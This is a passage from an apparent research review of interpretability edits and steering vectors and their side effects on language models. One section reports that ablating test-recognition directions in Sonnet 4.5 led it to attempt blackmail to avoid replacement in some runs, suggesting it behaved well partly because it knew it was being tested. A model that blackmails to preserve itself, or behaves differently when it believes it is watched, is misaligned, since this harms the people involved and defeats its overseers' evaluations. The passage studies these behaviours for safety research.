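On the first benchmark, the ablation removed most of the improvement from training but did not change the untrained model's score. This suggests that the improvement depended on the directions that training had made more active.

The second benchmark is less clear. The ablation raised the trained model's deception score by 0.18, more than half of its original 0.33 advantage over the untrained model, but it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10. The trained model therefore kept an advantage of 0.25, about three quarters of the original. So the ablation removed something both models used to resist the hidden instruction, and most of what training added seems to lie outside what was ablated.

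The untrained model is also an imperfect control. Ablation removes only as much of a direction as the activation contains. The researchers chose these words because they were more active in the trained model, so the same procedure probably made a smaller edit to the untrained model's activations. Removing equally active but unrelated directions from the trained model would show whether the size of the edit matters.

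### Removing signs that a scenario is a test

Another targeted ablation made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to attempt blackmail in a safety evaluation. The model played an assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and has access to compromising information about the person responsible. Without edits, it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated lens vectors for words that indicate an artificial situation, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

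Even with the ablation, the model usually refused, citing ethical principles that would apply in a real situation. The researchers conclude that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

In one of the invited commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that the written reasoning makes this result hard to interpret. The edit may only stop the model from writing certain words. Because each word influences the text that follows, omitting a sentence such as "this is a test" could change the model's decision even if its unwritten recognition of the test had no effect. He still expects a real effect in the reported direction, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

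The published figures allow a rough check of this argument. About 52 unedited runs did not mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen after ablation, about four of those runs should have included a blackmail attempt, but none did. This is some evidence that the representation affects behaviour even when the model doesn't mention a test. It isn't conclusive, because the runs came from only six prompts and those that didn't mention a test may have differed in other ways. A better experiment would give the edited and unedited models the same written reasoning and compare what they do next.

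### Outside commentaries and tests on open models

Dehaene and Naccache regard the language and line-width experiments as close parallels to human conscious access. They also proposed trace conditioning, in which people can learn an association across a gap in time only if they are aware of it. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic study, suggested an equivalent for Claude using sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always comes last when "violin" comes first, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Dehaene and colleagues report preliminary results that J-space ablation impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when there were words in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

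This design improves on the fourteen tasks by keeping the form of the answer the same. But longer gaps may make the task harder even without an ablation, and harder tasks are generally easier to disrupt. The test would be more convincing if the unedited model performed equally well at every gap length and an equally large control edit did not produce the same pattern.

In a separate commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are not convinced that these form a unified system. The lens selects directions that influence later outputs, so finding that its directions are influential doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little interaction between them. Ablating the ten most active vectors can't settle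 the question, because it would disrupt both kinds of task whether or not the directions share a mechanism.

They also point out that the model's real workspace may contain concepts that have no token, which would distort experiments that treat J-space as a whole. A task might therefore also seem unaffected by ablation because the model performs it with workspace concepts that the lens can't name and the ablation therefore leaves in place.

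Nanda's commentary also includes the replication on Qwen3.6-27B with 25 prompts mentioned earlier. He reproduced several of the main findings, with varying success:

- **Verbal report.** Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- **Languages and misspellings.** He replicated the recovery of intermediate concepts from multilingual prompts and misspelled words. On multilingual prompts, swaps also had the expected effect.
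- **Two-hop questions.** Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer was always at least as good. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and that pairs such as *France* and *Paris* were linearly related.
- **Poetry and arithmetic.** These did not replicate, which he thinks could reflect mistakes in the experiment or the weaker model.

The two-hop result matters most for selectivity. In Claude, swapping an intermediate took effect in earlier layers than swapping an answer, which was evidence that the model used the intermediate in a further step. If swapping the answer works better at every layer, an intermediate swap may succeed only because its vector resembles the answer's. The replication did not include the language and line-width swaps or the fourteen-task ablation, so it gives no direct evidence on whether lens edits spare automatic tasks in Qwen.

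Nanda and two colleagues also found that four Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" ranked high in Qwen's lens output after ambiguous sentences. Subtracting the tokens' lens vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun, continue a rhyme or respond to a request for wordplay, but ablating them had little effect. The researchers used the strongest edits that left the text coherent and counted only coherent, relevant answers, which reduces the risk that they were measuring general damage. But subtracting a vector can push an activation past zero into an unusual range, so the two results together are weak evidence that the model needs these directions.

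Wang and Reid ran eleven families of causal experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and on two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. They conclude that workspace content is selectively engaged in both looped models, as in Claude. They also found that whether a model can report a concept can depend on where the concept comes from. In 98% of cases, swaps changed Huginn's report of a concept it had computed itself. But when they injected a concept, Huginn named it in none of 97 cases, whereas Ouro could name injected concepts. Wang and Reid link this difference to Ouro's training, which scores the model's prediction after every loop.

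On two-hop questions, swaps succeeded in only 5 of 90 cases on Huginn. This doesn't show that Huginn answers such questions without lens directions, because a swap can't redirect an intermediate step that the model never takes. Asked to name the currency used before 2002 in the country shaped like a boot, Huginn wrongly answered "Euro", and its activations contained almost no trace of *Italy* at any layer. A failed swap shows that an ability is independent of lens directions only if the model has that ability.

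## Side effects of steering vectors and single-direction edits on other abilities

Researchers have tested steering vectors for side effects on far more models and behaviours than they have Jacobian-lens edits. The benchmarks in this section show how much damage to expect from editing one direction, but none includes a lens-based edit, so they can't show whether lens vectors cause less damage.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

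Asking for a behaviour in the prompt is usually the easiest alternative to steering. *AxBench* (2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts. For each concept, the steered model answers ten randomly chosen instructions at each steering strength, and a second model grades the answers for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues take their harmonic mean from this benchmark.

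Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and to eleven side effects, including losses in mathematics and truthfulness. One newer steering method, A-PSR, which learns its directions and adjusts their strength at each token, beat prompting on AxBench's score. But any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage, averaged over the eleven measures.

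The table shows part of the trade-off for the smaller model, with each method at the strength that gave the best AxBench score. Concept, relevance and fluency scores each range from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Fluency loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, other languages |
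|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

With the difference of means, relevance and fluency together lose more than the concept gains, even in English. In the other languages the concept gain stays at 0.31, but each loss more than doubles. Low strength doesn't explain this poor result, because weak edits normally have a low ratio of damage to effect.

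The choice of layer might explain some of it. All single-layer methods edited layer 20 because the developers of several learned methods had used it. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one, and a difference of means might work better at a different layer.

Some weak edits improved abilities they were not meant to affect. Reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on what the vector represents and not just on a small disturbance.

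### Behaviours that change along with the target

Ong, Sim and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and disclosing uncertainty, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, then generated answers to 96 prompts across that range. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

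Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These figures cover the full range of steering strengths, so a moderate edit would have smaller effects. A single pattern contrasting elaborate answers with terse ones accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects.

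Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity reached 23%. In the earlier example with *spider* and *ant*, the spillover equals the strength times the cosine between the two vectors, so it is the same whichever concept the researcher steers. But in 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, steering towards one behaviour increased the other, while steering towards the other decreased the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

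Later layers can transform a steering vector, so its overlaps with other directions at the edited layer may not predict all its side effects. Some side effects may also follow from the intended change. For example, making answers more thorough may add caveats, and making the model admit uncertainty may shorten its answers. Whether these changes count as damage depends on what the researcher wanted to keep fixed.

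Ong and colleagues predicted the direction of side effects better by taking the later layers into account. They used unsteered text to learn a map that carries a steering vector four or five layers forward, then read the result with a linear probe for each behaviour. This method predicted the right sign for 68–78% of the large side effects it flagged. An averaged Jacobian between the same two layers could also carry the vector forward.

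*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how steering against targets such as hallucination or social bias affects a model's other safety-related behaviour. The study tested five methods on 18 datasets. It measured side effects as the root-mean-square change in all the scores that the edit did not target, so unintended improvements count as much as losses.

Steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2 percentage points on average, whatever the target behaviour. But scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgements changed by more than 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 on the other models. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28 points to the left in one model and 25 points to the right in another.

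The standard version of these edits already includes a filter to limit side effects. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

### Removing one direction at every position

In the study of consecutive yes/no questions, Armstrong found that the side effects of an ablation can depend heavily on a single token. The ablated direction is the average difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" at the model's first answer. Armstrong set the component along this direction to its average value at every position, across the band of layers where later tokens read the first answer. The small side effects reported earlier come from a version that leaves the first token of the text unedited.

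The table compares the two versions. A standalone answer is the model's answer to a question asked on its own. It counts as kept if it doesn't change from yes to no or from no to yes.

| Model | Perplexity, all tokens edited | Perplexity, first token spared | Standalone answers kept, all tokens edited | Standalone answers kept, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.4 times as high | +10% | 83% | 94% |
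| Qwen3-1.7B | +86% | +0.3% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | +81% | +0.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | +44% | +1.3% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +15% | +0.3% | 30% | 91% |
| Other 14 models | 0 to +8% | 0 to +1% | 59–98% | 78–99% |

Many models direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and its activations contain a few extremely large values. Editing that token can therefore disturb the computation at every later position. On Gemma-2-27B, the edit lowered the MMLU score by 23 points when it included the first token, but by only 1.7 points when Armstrong left that token unchanged. Leaving it unchanged hardly reduced the intended effect, since at most 14% of the first answer's influence remained with either version.

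Using a weaker edit or fewer layers helped much less. With settings chosen to limit the damage, perplexity still rose by 61% in Qwen3-1.7B and almost quadrupled in Gemma-2-27B. The full edit tended to do the most damage in models where the direction was close to the main axis of variation in ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73), and a researcher can check how close it is before editing.

Perplexity was a poor measure of the remaining damage. In Qwen3-1.7B, leaving the first token unedited almost eliminated the rise in perplexity but changed more standalone answers. Because the direction comes from comparing "Yes" with "No", it also carries part of the model's general tendency to answer yes, which standalone answers depend on. Even when an answer stayed the same, its log-odds moved by an average of 0.2 to 5.6, depending on the model.

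MMLU is one of the few measures researchers have applied to both this kind of edit and lens-based edits. Scores changed little under both heavy J-space ablation and Armstrong's ablation with the first token left unedited, but the models and edits differ too much to conclude that the two ablations are equally selective.

### Vectors that contain more than the intended concept

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the honest examples are longer than the dishonest ones, the vector also represents length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that spurious biases contributed substantially to the effect of steering on individual inputs. For some concepts, the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour.

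The contrast between elaborate and terse answers in Ong and colleagues' results may have a similar cause. Prompts that express a behaviour may call for more detail than prompts that suppress it, in which case many of the vectors would share a component for detail. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured side effects, so any such component would have to represent more than length.

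Another approach is to change the vector so that it has fewer side effects. *STR* (2026) describes SAE-Targeted Steering, which learns a linear model of how steering vectors change the features of a sparse autoencoder. It then constructs a vector meant to raise one chosen feature while changing the others less.

Damage also depends on which inputs receive the vector. Suppose a behaviour's reading averages 0 on inputs without it and 2 on inputs with it. Adding 2 raises the first group's average to 2, but it raises the second group's to 4, a level the model may never have reached without steering. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that steering can harm performance on a large share of inputs even when its average effect is positive. Researchers usually construct a vector to turn negative examples into positive ones, without accounting for its effect on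 examples that are already positive.

Side effects grow with steering strength and with the number of vectors. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites a study in which low strengths changed behaviour without reducing other abilities, while higher strengths reduced them increasingly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied several vectors at once and found that both the traits and the coherence of the text weakened as vectors were added. None of the combination methods it tested avoided this. Vectors built from prompts that ask for a style also lost much of their effect when applied to summaries and emails.

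### Adding a persona vector during training

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent character traits such as sycophancy. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that show the trait and on answers that show its opposite. A researcher can add the vector to a finished model's activations, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Adding a bad trait's vector during fine-tuning makes the model less likely to learn that trait from the data.

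In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. A judge then scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for a trait they call "evil". The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 when they had added the persona vector at layer 20. On milder data, adding the vector lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

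The gradient partly explains this protection. Training on these data normally pushes activations further along the trait's direction, but the push reverses when the vector is already added. When the researchers removed this component of the gradient, the protection weakened but did not disappear.

To measure the side effects on learning, researchers rewrote all the malicious answers in capital letters. An ideal method would let the model learn the capitals but not the malice. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 99.4% capitals, while fine-tuning with the vector at strength 2 gave 50.8%. At strength 3 or more, the vector prevented nearly all of the malice but also stopped the model from learning the capitals.

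The 50.8% figure depends partly on the vector's strength, which the researchers chose so that its side effects would match those of inoculation prompting. That method adds a prompt that asks for the trait during training and removes it afterwards. At that strength, the two methods protected about equally well, with trait scores of 31.5 for inoculation prompting and 37.5 for the vector. The vector was much better at reducing a trait the model already had. When a model already trained on the malicious answers was trained on them further, its final score was 61 points lower with the vector than without it, while inoculation with a bank of three prompts made a difference of less than 1 point.

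### Editing only when the concept is present

Applying a vector only to inputs that need it may avoid harming the others. Siu and colleagues tested a method that compares each prompt's activations with a condition vector and steers only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. For most targets, this reduced side effects compared with steering every prompt, with similar or better effectiveness. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only minor side effects.

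Conditional steering did not work well for social bias, because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions that the researchers had used to set the threshold, and the condition triggered too often. The condition also does not prevent side effects on inputs that trigger it. On Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still left the model far more biased and worse at moral judgements.

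*PERSONA* (2026) instead predicts a steering strength for each input. The predicted strengths were close to zero on MMLU questions, so the preserved scores show that the method avoids steering when it isn't needed, but not that its vectors are harmless when active.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, erase a concept by checking each entry of the activation separately. They set an entry to zero only when its value lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are that entry's mean and standard deviation over inputs that contain the concept. They limit the edit to this range because one entry may respond to several concepts but take different values for each.

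They tested this on text classification by erasing one class at a time, such as sports news. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped on the erased class and on the others. AG-News has 4 classes and DBPedia has 14.

| Model and dataset | Erased class, entries always zeroed | Erased class, zeroed only in range | Other classes, entries always zeroed | Other classes, zeroed only in range |
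|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The two methods erase the target class almost equally well, so comparing their damage is fair. Using the range reduces the damage in every row, but on Llama the other classes still lose between half and two thirds of their accuracy. This loss hardly shows in general measures such as perplexity and MMLU. With the range, Llama's MMLU score stayed within half a point of the original and its perplexity rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with a rise to between 11.6 and 12.8 without the range.

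These experiments edit individual entries, but the same rule could apply to a direction v by editing an activation h only when its reading h · v lies in the concept's usual range. Haider and colleagues report that ranges also help with steering and with editing sparse-autoencoder features. A lens-coordinate swap is similarly selective without a threshold, because it changes almost nothing when neither concept is present. These studies don't test whether this makes the swap less damaging than a conditional steering vector.

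### Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

Editing fewer components might also limit the damage. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use patching to choose which attention heads to steer. In one of their tasks, the model answers a question once in prose and once in verse. They run the prose prompt again with one head's output taken from the verse run, and measure how much this raises the probability of the verse answer relative to the prose answer. They repeat this for every head and steer the ones with the largest effects.

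They tried 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads for each of three tasks, three models and three kinds of steering. An answer counted as a success only if it got the highest grade for the concept, relevance and fluency. The average success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by probe accuracy and 27% for random heads. Heads chosen by disabling them did no better than random heads, at 26%, perhaps because several heads carry the same information.

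These averages are low partly because they include many poor settings. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of task and model. Performance on new datasets varied much more, at 10–30% for reducing sycophancy and 20–80% for verse.

The methods that found the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to cause the largest drops in MMLU scores. This could be partly because the methods were compared at equal strength instead of equal effect. But steering every head at the lowest strength also often worked on the original prompts and barely reduced MMLU scores, which suggests that a strong edit to a few heads can harm other abilities more than a weak edit to all of them. Spreading the edit did sometimes make answers less fluent or relevant.

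### Affine edits and typical activations

Siu and colleagues compared directional ablation, which sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, with ACE, an affine edit that instead moves that component towards its average on examples without the behaviour. The table shows the ratio of intended effect to side effects. Higher is better, and a negative value means the edit made the target behaviour worse.

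| Target and edit | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, set to zero | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Social bias, set to zero | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Social bias, ACE | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |

ACE did worse than ordinary ablation on social bias in all three models and clearly better on hallucination in only one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement value, because ordinary ablation edited every layer and ACE edited only one. The ratio can also favour an edit that does very little. None of the bias edits closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

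Other results suggest that a typical value is not always safe. Armstrong's ablation also used an average, but one that excluded the first token, so the full edit gave the first token a value typical of other positions. In Haider and colleagues' experiments on Llama, replacing whole entries with a mean raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, more than setting them to zero. Restricting the replacement to the concept's range kept the increase below 0.7.

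In the toxicity experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, matching both the mean and the spread of activations removed more toxicity than matching the mean alone, but it also did more damage. A fair test of its selectivity would have to weaken it until both maps removed the same amount of toxicity, then compare the damage.
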